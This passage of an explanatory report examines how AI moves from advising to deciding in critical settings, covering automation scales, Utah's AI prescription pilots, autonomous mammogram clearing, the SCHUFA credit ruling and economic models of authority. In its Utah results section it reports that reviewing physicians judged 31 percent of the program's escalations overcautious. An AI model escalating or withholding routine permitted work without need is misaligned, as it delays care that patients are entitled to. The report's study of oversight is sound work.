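# When AI decides instead of advising: work, accountability and delegated power in critical settings

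## What it means to hold a decision

Most organisations that adopted artificial intelligence (AI) for important decisions first used it for advice. A program marked a suspicious patch on a scan, or ranked benefit claims by the likelihood of fraud, and a doctor or an official then decided what to do. This is *decision support*, in which the AI informs or recommends and a person authorises each case before anything happens. Some systems in medicine, public administration, transport and defence now decide by themselves. Their output takes effect without a person authorising that case beforehand, an arrangement called *decision replacement*.

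The difference matters most in a *critical setting*, where a wrong decision can take away someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood and is also hard to undo. A bank that wrongly blocks a card payment annoys the customer but can usually fix the mistake the same day, whereas a hospital that gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner may be unable to reverse the harm. The same administrative act, such as renewing a prescription, can be critical for a blood thinner but not for a mild skin cream.

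### The four parts of a decision

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, describes every human activity as a sequence of data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. Its example is a visit to the doctor about a pain. X-rays and blood tests are the data. The prediction is the diagnosis, with a forecast of what each treatment would do. Judgment is weighing those forecasts against the patient's age, family and feelings about side effects. The treatment is the action, and the outcome is recovery, if the treatment works. Data and outcome are peripheral to the question of who decides, and "action" combines two steps that should be separated, choosing an option and carrying it out. For this question, then, a decision has four parts: prediction, judgment, choice and execution.

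*Prediction* here means using the information one has to fill in information one lacks. It need not concern the future, so a diagnosis counts. *Judgment* is much narrower than in everyday speech: it is the work of finding out how good or bad each possible result would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, wrote the distinction into the standard mathematics of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks an action x from a set X without knowing the true state of the world, θ. A prediction supplies a signal s, and with it a probability distribution F(θ|s) over the possible states. Each pairing of an action with a state has a payoff, u(x, θ). The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

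max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s)

The usual theory treats u as known, but in the model of Agrawal and colleagues somebody has to spend time and effort discovering it. Prediction supplies F, judgment supplies u, and choice is the maximising. Execution does not appear in the formula. They give the example of a bank checking a card transaction. The bank would refuse a transaction it knew was fraudulent and approve one it knew was legitimate, so it needs judgment only when it is unsure. It then has to work out how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying for a fraud, and more data about the transaction will not settle that.

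In a prescription example with invented figures, a woman of sixty has taken the same blood-pressure drug for years. Her supply runs out on Friday, and her yearly kidney test is overdue. The clinic can renew now or hold the renewal until she has had the test. A program reads her record and predicts a 3 percent chance that her kidneys have worsened, so that the drug might harm her. Someone must then judge how bad that harm would be compared with the nuisance of holding, which means a trip to the laboratory and perhaps a week without the drug. One physician scores the harm at 100 and holding at 4, whatever the state of her kidneys. Renewing has an expected harm of 0.03 × 100 = 3, which is less than 4, so the clinic renews. A second physician, who thinks a week's gap matters less and scores holding at 2, would hold the renewal. The physicians accept the same prediction but choose differently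 because their judgments differ. The remaining step, execution, is getting the order to the pharmacy.

An AI can take over the prediction. Once the numbers are in place, choice is arithmetic. Execution needs a connection to the pharmacy and permission to use it, which Utah has granted in a pilot programme. Judgment is the disputed part, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have changed their position on it. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they wrote that only humans provide judgment, because only humans can express what different results are worth to them. Their 2019 chapter kept that assumption but added that people can encode their judgment in a machine in advance, and that this is what automation consists of. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they accepted that generative AI supplies some aspects of judgment too.

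One way to put judgment into a machine is to write it down. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) write in *Artificial Intelligence* that automating a whole decision requires someone to be able to specify the desired action for every prediction the system might produce. In the clinic, that could be a one-line rule to renew if the risk is below 4 percent and otherwise hold. The other way is to train the machine to imitate people. Developers of self-driving cars recorded what human drivers did in millions of kilometres of traffic and trained systems to predict what a driver would do next. A reader commenting on the 2016 article pointed out that human judgment complements a machine that predicts the state of the world, but a machine that predicts the human's action replaces that judgment as well. The objection seems right, and it makes the 2018 claim look too strong. A system trained on ten thousand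 past renewals would absorb its physicians' view of how much a week's gap matters, even if nobody had ever stated it.

By either route, a machine can't revise the values once the case is in front of it. Agrawal and colleagues represent this loss in the 2025 paper by multiplying the judgment a person would bring to the case by a factor between 0 and 1. If the woman mentions that she leaves on Saturday for a month somewhere without a pharmacy, a physician will see at once that holding the renewal has become far more harmful. A rule written without travel in mind won't account for that. In the 2019 chapter, however, Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines could handle not only the common cases, where people already know the best action, but also the most obscure ones, where nobody does and a safe default will do. Human judgment would then be useful for the cases in between, which are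 uncommon but still predictable enough to be worth thinking about.

### Who has the right to decide

A *decision right* is the recognised power to settle a question for an organisation or a public body. Doing the work that leads up to a decision does not confer this right. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1951 that an employment contract can seldom specify what the employee should do in every circumstance, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that such contracts often allocate decision rights instead. In the clinic, a receptionist takes the renewal request, a nurse checks the record and a pharmacist may query the dose, but the prescriber holds the right to approve the renewal.

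*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) similarly defines authority as permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential action. It ties authority to single actions rather than job titles, so proposing, approving, executing and stopping may each belong to a different party. The paper is about research laboratories, where a program with the role of "critic" can find a fault in a plan but have no power to halt the work. The same distinction applies in hospitals and benefit offices with little change.

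An AI can also change who holds a decision right without holding it itself. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued in *From prediction to transformation* (2022) that when predictions become extremely accurate, decision rights move to wherever human judgment is still needed. If a program estimates kidney risk better than any physician, the best person to decide on the renewal may be the nurse who knows how the patient lives.

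Whoever holds a decision right in a critical setting usually holds it on someone else's behalf. Economists call the party being acted for the *principal* and the party that acts for it the *agent*. A patient is a principal and her physician is her agent, but the physician is also an agent of the clinic, whose interests may differ from the patient's. In computing, an "AI agent" is a program that carries out several steps on its own, whether or not it decides anything for anyone. One that only drafts letters for a clerk to sign makes no decisions on anyone's behalf. A crude script that rejects late benefit claims is an agent in the economists' sense, even though it contains no AI, because it acts for the agency that runs it.

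### Two scales of automation

Engineers have been grading the handover from person to machine since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if the program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The largest step is from 5 to 6, because the computer no longer needs approval and goes ahead if the person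 does nothing.

A single ladder cannot describe a system that is highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. Sheridan later worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens on a version that, as Zheng and colleagues recount, separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each function can have its own level. The list resembles the economists' four parts, except that it includes judgment in selecting a decision rather than listing it separately.

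*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a newer scale for medicine, with five levels. The table applies them to the renewal.

| Level | Name | What it could mean for the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The program displays the current dose and the date of the last kidney test |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The program recommends renewing, and the physician writes the order |
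| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The program prepares the complete order, which goes to the pharmacy once the physician confirms it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The program renews by itself within fixed limits, such as a list of permitted drugs |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The program manages the treatment over months, ordering tests and changing doses as results arrive |

Two boundaries on this scale matter most. Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2 the system prepares an action that is ready to execute, and they require explicit, informed authorisation of the particular case before release. A physician who agrees with the program has to write the order at A1 but only has to click at A2. The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, above which the system acts without anyone authorising the case at the time. Someone has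 approved a policy, perhaps a protocol covering thousands of patients, but without seeing the particular patient.

The rest of this report draws the line between decision support and decision replacement at the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3. Other work on clinical AI draws it in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical transition at its own Level 3, where the system moves from advising to delegated execution. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously as different degrees of agency. Practitioners also seem to make this distinction without prompting. In the interviews behind *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished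 consulting a tool from delegating work to it, although the interviewers' briefing had not. Agreement on where to draw the line is not evidence about safety on either side of it. Liu and Liu do not claim that their worked applications establish that delegated action is safe, only that they show how to classify a system. They still want independent tests of whether different people using the scale would reach the same classification.

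The scale applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. One program might renew blood-pressure prescriptions at A3 but only advise on dose changes, at A1. Another example is Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests three short answers to an incoming email. Most users still decide what to send, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that an executive assistant typically drafts replies for someone else to approve, so for that worker the feature automates the whole task.

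Product names are a poor guide for the same reason. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) uses the name "autonomous decision support" for an arrangement in which the AI decides some cases outright and advises on the rest. The cases it decides are replacement, despite the name. The American Medical Association also works function by function. Its non-binding framework of October 2026, which Kallur summarises in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, covers what the AI may do and under what conditions, and allows the AI's authority to grow or shrink as evidence comes in. Liu and Liu do not treat a higher level as progress either, since A1 or A2 may remain right for a task indefinitely.

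### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents describe the person's position more often than the machine's level. They place the person in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle from information to decision to action and back. A diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) gives the common definitions. With a human *in the loop*, the AI recommends and a person reviews and approves before any action. With a human *on the loop*, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if necessary. With a human *out of the loop*, the AI decides and acts without human review.

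*Over the loop* has no settled meaning, and some writers use it as another name for on the loop. It is more useful as a term for a person who doesn't normally see individual cases but sets the limits, reviews the results in bulk and can switch the system off. The head of a clinic who decides which drugs the program may renew, and reads the error figures each month, is over the loop. On the clinical scale, people are in the loop at A2 and below, and on or over it at A3 and A4. Supervision from on the loop also depends on having time to step in. A supervisor who spots a wrong renewal an hour later can phone the pharmacy, but once the patient has taken the tablets, the supervisor can only limit the damage. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore recommends placing the human check before an irreversible action instead of adding it as a nominal last step.

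All these terms describe positions on paper, and practice can differ. Economists discuss this as the difference between formal and real authority. *IA en salud* (2026), an Infobae opinion article on hospital AI, argues that physicians can keep their autonomy formally but lose it in practice if accepting the machine's recommendation takes one click, while questioning it means reconstructing the information and filling in forms. It proposes that hospitals test a tool before adopting it by planting wrong recommendations among right ones, to see whether staff catch the wrong ones without rejecting the right ones. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the result. Otherwise, it risks becoming ceremonial. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*,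 existing rules do not define what level of review remains meaningful as systems become more autonomous.

An arrangement can move from one level to another with no change to the software. A physician who confirms 120 prepared renewals in an hour has thirty seconds for each, including the time to open the record. A2, as Liu and Liu define it, requires authorisation that is informed and specific to the case, and thirty seconds is not enough for that when a patient has an overdue kidney test and takes four other drugs. The clinic would describe the arrangement as A2, with a human in the loop, but for this patient it is closer to A3, even though a physician's name is on the order.

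## Where support ends and replacement begins: hard cases

The legal terms of Utah's best-known medical AI pilot let a program authorise prescription renewals, but so far physicians have still approved every one.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic is a telehealth company whose chatbot questions patients about their health and can hand them over to a physician. Utah runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a state office can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time and use the results to decide whether the rules should change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties had signed by late October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, allows Doctronic to use its program to authorise renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

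A patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The program checks this against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The agreement has three phases. In phase one, covering the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, the program sends the renewal itself and a physician reviews it afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Delegation begins in phase two, even though a physician still reviews every case, because the review no longer comes before the renewal is sent. A state that only counted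 reviewed cases would miss this change, but a patient may have been taking the tablets for a week by the time a physician disagrees.

Press accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, whereas the signed agreement specifies 250 patients in all. The state has since adopted a rule similar to the one Becker's reported. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, still subject to the office's approval.

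The change makes sense arithmetically, because the agreement lists 192 drugs and 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug. But even if reviewers find no serious error in 250 independent cases within a group, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases) at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. Much also depends on how the office draws the groups. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a powerful blood thinner. If the groups follow those classes, 250 prescriptions made up mostly of aspirin could release apixaban from prior review.

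### Which phase the pilot is in

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) introduced Doctronic as "autonomous AI" and the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. In the same release, the state senator who sponsored the sandbox law promised that automation would support human judgment, not replace it. Becker's described renewals "without physician involvement". These accounts were premature, as the state confirmed in April that the pilot was still in phase one. In July, Matthew Perrone of the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October, Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de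 hol az orvos?* (2026) described a physician still approving each recommendation before it reached the pharmacy.

"Autonomous" therefore described what the agreement would eventually permit. Up to October, Doctronic operated as decision support at level A2, where the program prepares an order and a person releases it. The agreement's first twelve months also ended in October 2026, and the office treats any continuation as a decision it has to make, not an automatic renewal.

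### What the program may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists four exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Becker's also listed pain management drugs as an exclusion, but the agreement's list of covered drugs includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several stronger anti-inflammatories.

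The exclusion of drugs that need laboratory monitoring seems inconsistent with the list of drugs the program may renew, which includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself lists kidney values as relevant. By the memorandum's own account, Surescripts records what pharmacies dispensed, but not test results or physicians' notes. The woman with the overdue kidney test would be a difficult case for such a program because it might have only her word on whether she had taken the test. The office considered requiring access to each patient's full health record but decided only to encourage it, partly because 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service.

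### Five months of results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published in May 2026 for the pilot's first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. They judged 31 percent of the escalations overcautious.

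For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommendations to renew, of which physicians accepted about 655 and questioned about 65. Of the 280 escalations, they judged about 87 unnecessary. The 65 matter most for delegation because in phase two those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy before any physician could ask for more information.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a more favourable figure. When the reviewing physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. That would reduce the 65 to about 22. But the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fair check would also have sent a second physician some of the 655 accepted renewals. The reviewers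 were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

Whether 91 percent is good enough depends on the comparison. Legion Health, another company in the sandbox, renews psychiatric drugs under stricter terms. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion to reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Doctronic's terms make physician agreement a benchmark without setting a number, and Doctronic would miss Legion's threshold even on the 97 percent figure. But the state told the licensing board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI* (State of Utah), that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with one another. If so, a physician might not meet Legion's threshold either.

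Agreement is only a proxy for safety. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had classed the disagreements as carrying between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. Few incidents should be expected when a physician checks every renewal first. The office also acknowledged in the note that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

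The program may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, given the overcautious escalations. The office says it is in no hurry for that. If Doctronic did retune the program, the phase-one reviews would apply to an older version that escalated more readily than the one about to act alone. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has raised the broader worry that once a system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at adoption.

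### The dispute with the licensing board

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had launched. On clinical grounds, they argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

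The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot at any time. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have deliberated in a public meeting.

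The reply is convincing about phase one, but the board's objection applied mainly to what comes after it. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were reviewing renewals in the current phase, but objected to any plan for an AI to approve them without a physician's review at the time. The state refused to suspend the pilot mainly because a physician reviews every refill decision before it takes effect, which will no longer be true when phase two begins.

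The procedural dispute reflects a deeper disagreement about whether renewing a prescription is a decision at all. Doctronic's proposal treats most renewals as routine administration and observes that clinicians often renew without contacting the patient. The office's memorandum agrees that in ordinary primary care a covering clinician frequently approves a queue of refills with limited review of each, though it notes that national data on this are thin. Both the board and the memorandum may be right, because the board was describing what a refill ought to involve and the memorandum was describing common practice. A program that asks every patient about side effects could improve on a hurried review and still fall short of the board's standard. The memorandum acknowledges the weak point in the state's case, which is that the pilot targets long-term illness, where up-to-date test results matter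 most.

The board did get some changes. The state has removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from Doctronic's list. The May memorandum proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel answer screening questions about bleeding before each refill, and that any positive answer go to a physician. It also proposed changes to the company's liability terms. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

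### Acne creams

Nolla Health's pilot, which opened to patients in October 2026, gives the software more of the decision than Doctronic's does. Nolla's app examines photographs of the patient's face, grades the acne, chooses a treatment and issues a first prescription. It can only choose from treatment pathways approved in advance. The pilot is open to adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne and covers eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The table compares the pilot's stages, as reported in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), with those of the two renewal pilots.

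| Pilot | Physician approves before release | Program releases, physician reviews every case later | Physician reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 percent, monthly |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample, monthly |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Sample, weekly |

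HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives different figures for Nolla, with weekly review for 400 patients and then a monthly check of at least 10 percent. The patient numbers agree if the 500 in the other account include the first 100, but the review intervals conflict. In both accounts, the program starts to decide alone after 100 patients.

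Nolla's program makes a diagnosis, which Doctronic's never does, yet Nolla reaches delegation after fewer patients because the likely harms are less serious. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, says the most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient can also stop using a cream. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Prescribing an acne cream is a better candidate for replacement under that rule than renewing apixaban, even though the acne program does more of a doctor's work. The licensing board was also involved earlier this time. Nolla met with the board before the state gave approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

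### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Breast screening in Europe is a clearer case of replacement. Screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, though most show nothing wrong. On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European safety certification for a system that reports some mammograms as normal by itself and sends the rest to radiologists. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, says it is the first breast-screening AI cleared to report examinations as clearly normal independently (TechRepublic, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, 2026).

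This is *selective automation*, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Nobody authorises an individual normal report, before or after it is issued. The system can clear a woman but can't recall her for further tests, so the only mistake it can make alone is to miss a cancer, which is the mistake that matters most in screening. A Utah physician who reviews a renewal the next day can still phone the patient, but a cancer in a mammogram that no person has read may go unnoticed until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

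Vara's safeguard monitors the cancer detection rate, recall rate and equipment at each screening site. If these move outside set limits, it stops the automatic reports at that site and returns every mammogram to radiologists. It can detect a system that is getting worse, but it can't identify individual women whose cancer the AI missed.

The main study behind the product is PRAIM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 with standard double reading, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). These are strong results for decision support, but radiologists remained responsible for reading the mammograms, including those the AI classified as normal.

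Suppose, for example, that the system marks 60,000 of 100,000 mammograms as clearly normal, and 15 of those contain a cancer that a radiologist would spot. If radiologists still read them, they recall the 15 women, and the cancers count towards the detection rate of AI-supported screening. If nobody reads them, the 15 women receive a normal result. Settling the question would require the number of cancers radiologists found among the mammograms the AI had marked as normal, together with those that came to light between screenings. That number can't be calculated from PRAIM's overall detection rate.

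### A person who approves everything

In the opposite case, a person is present for every decision but may not be making any of them. Suppose a clerk in a benefits office must approve each recommendation to continue or stop a payment. Over a year she receives 20,000 recommendations and approves them all. If 2 percent were wrong, 400 people received a wrong decision, the same number as without her review. The program is formally decision support, but its recommendations determined every outcome.

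A perfect approval rate alone does not prove this, since the program might have been right every time. Telling the two situations apart would take other evidence, such as her time on each file or her score on a planted-error test like the one proposed for hospitals. The available evidence is better for Doctronic's reviewers than for the clerk. They questioned 9 percent of the renewals and thought nearly a third of the escalations unnecessary, so they were evidently forming their own views. But Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that with doctors in the loop, "the AI is still doing all the work".

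A physician's name on the order is even weaker evidence that a physician made the decision. Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries one, in every phase. The office explains that a physician approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", which uses the same word for approving a case and approving a policy. The Doctronic agreement even protects clinicians from certain disciplinary rules when their only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

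### The credit score that decided

This problem arose in European law in a dispute over credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

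SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts, but it does not lend money. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision, so the score appeared to be decision support.

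The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The EU judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would be less protected, because she would have to ask the lender for an explanation and the lender usually doesn't know how the score works. They left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

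Under the ruling, the lender's behaviour is decisive, so the score can be the decision even if an employee signs every refusal. The court set no percentage to define "strongly", which leaves the threshold open. A lender who rejects 99 of 100 low-scoring applicants presumably meets it, but one who rejects 70 after looking at their income and savings is harder to classify. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities had already covered the clerk's case in 2018, requiring human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

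### Whether a physician can check the reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, draws the line elsewhere. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, and the FDA updated its guidance on that exemption in January 2026. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, explained in the Los Angeles Times that software is exempt if it lets a physician independently review the basis of a recommendation. For example, a program that warns of a dangerous drug interaction before the physician signs would be exempt. Software that deals directly with patients or advises in an emergency has no equivalent exemption. The 2016 exemption also doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a system like Vara's would count as a device in the United States even if a radiologist checked every result.

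Software can pass the FDA's test if a physician is able to read the reasons for its recommendation, even if the physician never does. The test would therefore miss the clerk. But it does catch recommendations that nobody could check, which the other tests can overlook, so SCHUFA's secret formula would fail it.

Zikry, who works for a company that uses AI in medicine and wants a uniform federal standard, concludes that the most autonomous clinical AI is the least regulated. His own account suggests a narrower point, that a federal decision about such systems is missing, since he presumes they remain under full FDA oversight. The FDA told Politico that Doctronic's pilot was outside its remit, and Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raises the same question about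 Nolla, because a state sandbox can suspend state rules but not federal ones.

The table applies the three tests to the cases, using the FDA's idea as a general question and setting aside its legal scope.

| Case | Does a person authorise it beforehand? | Does the result follow the machine's output? | Can a professional check the basis in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, phase one | Yes, a physician | Usually, though physicians questioned 9 percent of renewals | Yes |
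| Doctronic from phase two, Nolla after 100 patients | No | Yes | No, only after release |
| Vara, mammogram reported as normal | No | Yes | No radiologist looks |
| Clerk who approves everything | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but she doesn't |
| Lender who follows a credit score | Yes, the lender | Almost always, if the score is low | No, the formula is secret |

Asking who authorised the case beforehand is enough to classify Vara and the later phases in Utah, and an outsider can answer that question from the time stamps on the orders. It does not work for the clerk and the lender, because they give their approval beforehand but it may change nothing. The European question works better for them, but answering it requires a record of how often the person departed from the machine's output and what happened when the output was wrong.

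## Who should hold the final say: an economic model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In these terms, the benefits clerk who approves every recommendation has formal authority, while the program has real authority. The paper explains how different parties can come to hold the two, and why an organisation might give someone the final say even when it could make the better choice itself.

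### Why people work harder when they decide

Aghion and Tirole imagine a principal and an agent choosing among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. A principal with formal authority can overrule the agent, and she does so if her own research leads her to prefer a different project. If she has learned nothing, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his project is at least acceptable. Real authority therefore goes to whoever has the information. A manager with too many files to investigate loses real authority over most of them, even though she keeps the formal right to overrule.

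Software can gain real authority in the same way. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire it by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even if managers still sign off every decision.

A principal who keeps formal authority discourages the agent from investigating. If he spends a day finding the project he likes best and she then overrules him, he has wasted the day. If he holds the right to decide, she can't overrule him, so he has more reason to investigate, but she loses control over which project he picks. Aghion and Tirole also expect a principal to hand over decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to her, because he'll accept lower wages in exchange.

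They also describe a compromise, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse his decision later. She does so only if the mistake is worse than the trouble of undoing it. The second phase of Utah's renewal pilot has this form, with the program as the agent. Calling back a patient who has already collected her tablets is more trouble than withholding an order, so physicians might let some renewals stand that they would have questioned in the first phase. Measured agreement between physicians and the program could therefore rise from one phase to the next even if the program doesn't improve.

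*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the theory in a Zurich laboratory, mostly on students. Principals and agents faced 35 cards, of which one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent and the rest were worthless. Each player could pay for a better chance of seeing all the cards. Players in control searched harder than subordinates, as predicted, but the gap was wider than the theory implies. Between 30 and 50 percent of subordinates made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing. Principals were also reluctant to give up authority, delegating in only about 40 percent of the cases where it would have been profitable. Losing the final say may therefore discourage people more than self-interest alone would predict. However, these players were competing with other people, and being overruled by software could feel different.

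### Putting an AI in the model

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the principal's own research with an AI. In the running example of the clinic, the clinic is the principal and the physician is its agent. For each patient there are several possible courses of action, with these payoffs:

| Option | Worth to the clinic | Worth to the physician |
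|---|---|---|
| The clinic's favourite | B | βb |
| The physician's favourite | αB | b |
| A bad option | −K_P | −K_H |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

The alignment parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1. If α is 0.8, the clinic gets 80 percent of its best result when the physician's preferred option is chosen, and if β is 0.5, the physician gets half of her best result when the clinic's preferred option is chosen. The clinic might want a 30-day renewal with a kidney test booked, while the physician would rather renew for 90 days and deal with the test at the next visit. At the start, nobody knows which option is which for this patient, and the bad option is bad enough that nobody will choose without learning more.

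The physician learns the payoffs with probability e, which is her effort, at a personal cost g(e) that rises more steeply the harder she works. The AI learns them with probability E, its reliability, at no extra cost per case. When it does, it identifies the clinic's favourite. In this model, an unreliable AI often has no answer, and everyone can see when it has none. Real systems also give wrong answers confidently, which the basic model leaves out.

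Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The clinic gives the final say to the physician or to the AI.
2. The physician chooses her effort.
3. Whichever of them lacks the final say reports what it has found, in a form the other can verify.
4. Whichever has the final say picks an option.

Suppose the physician has the final say. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't but the AI has, she accepts its recommendation. The expected payoffs to the clinic (u_P) and the physician (u_H) are:

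u_P = eαB + (1 − e)EB

u_H = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has the final say, it picks the clinic's favourite whenever it has an answer, and the physician's finding counts only when it has none:

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB

u_H = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The second arrangement resembles selective automation, as in Vara's mammogram system.

The physician keeps adding effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brings in. With the final say, learning the payoffs earns her b, but she gives up the Eβb she could have expected from relying on the AI. Her effort therefore satisfies

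(1 − βE)b = g′(e)

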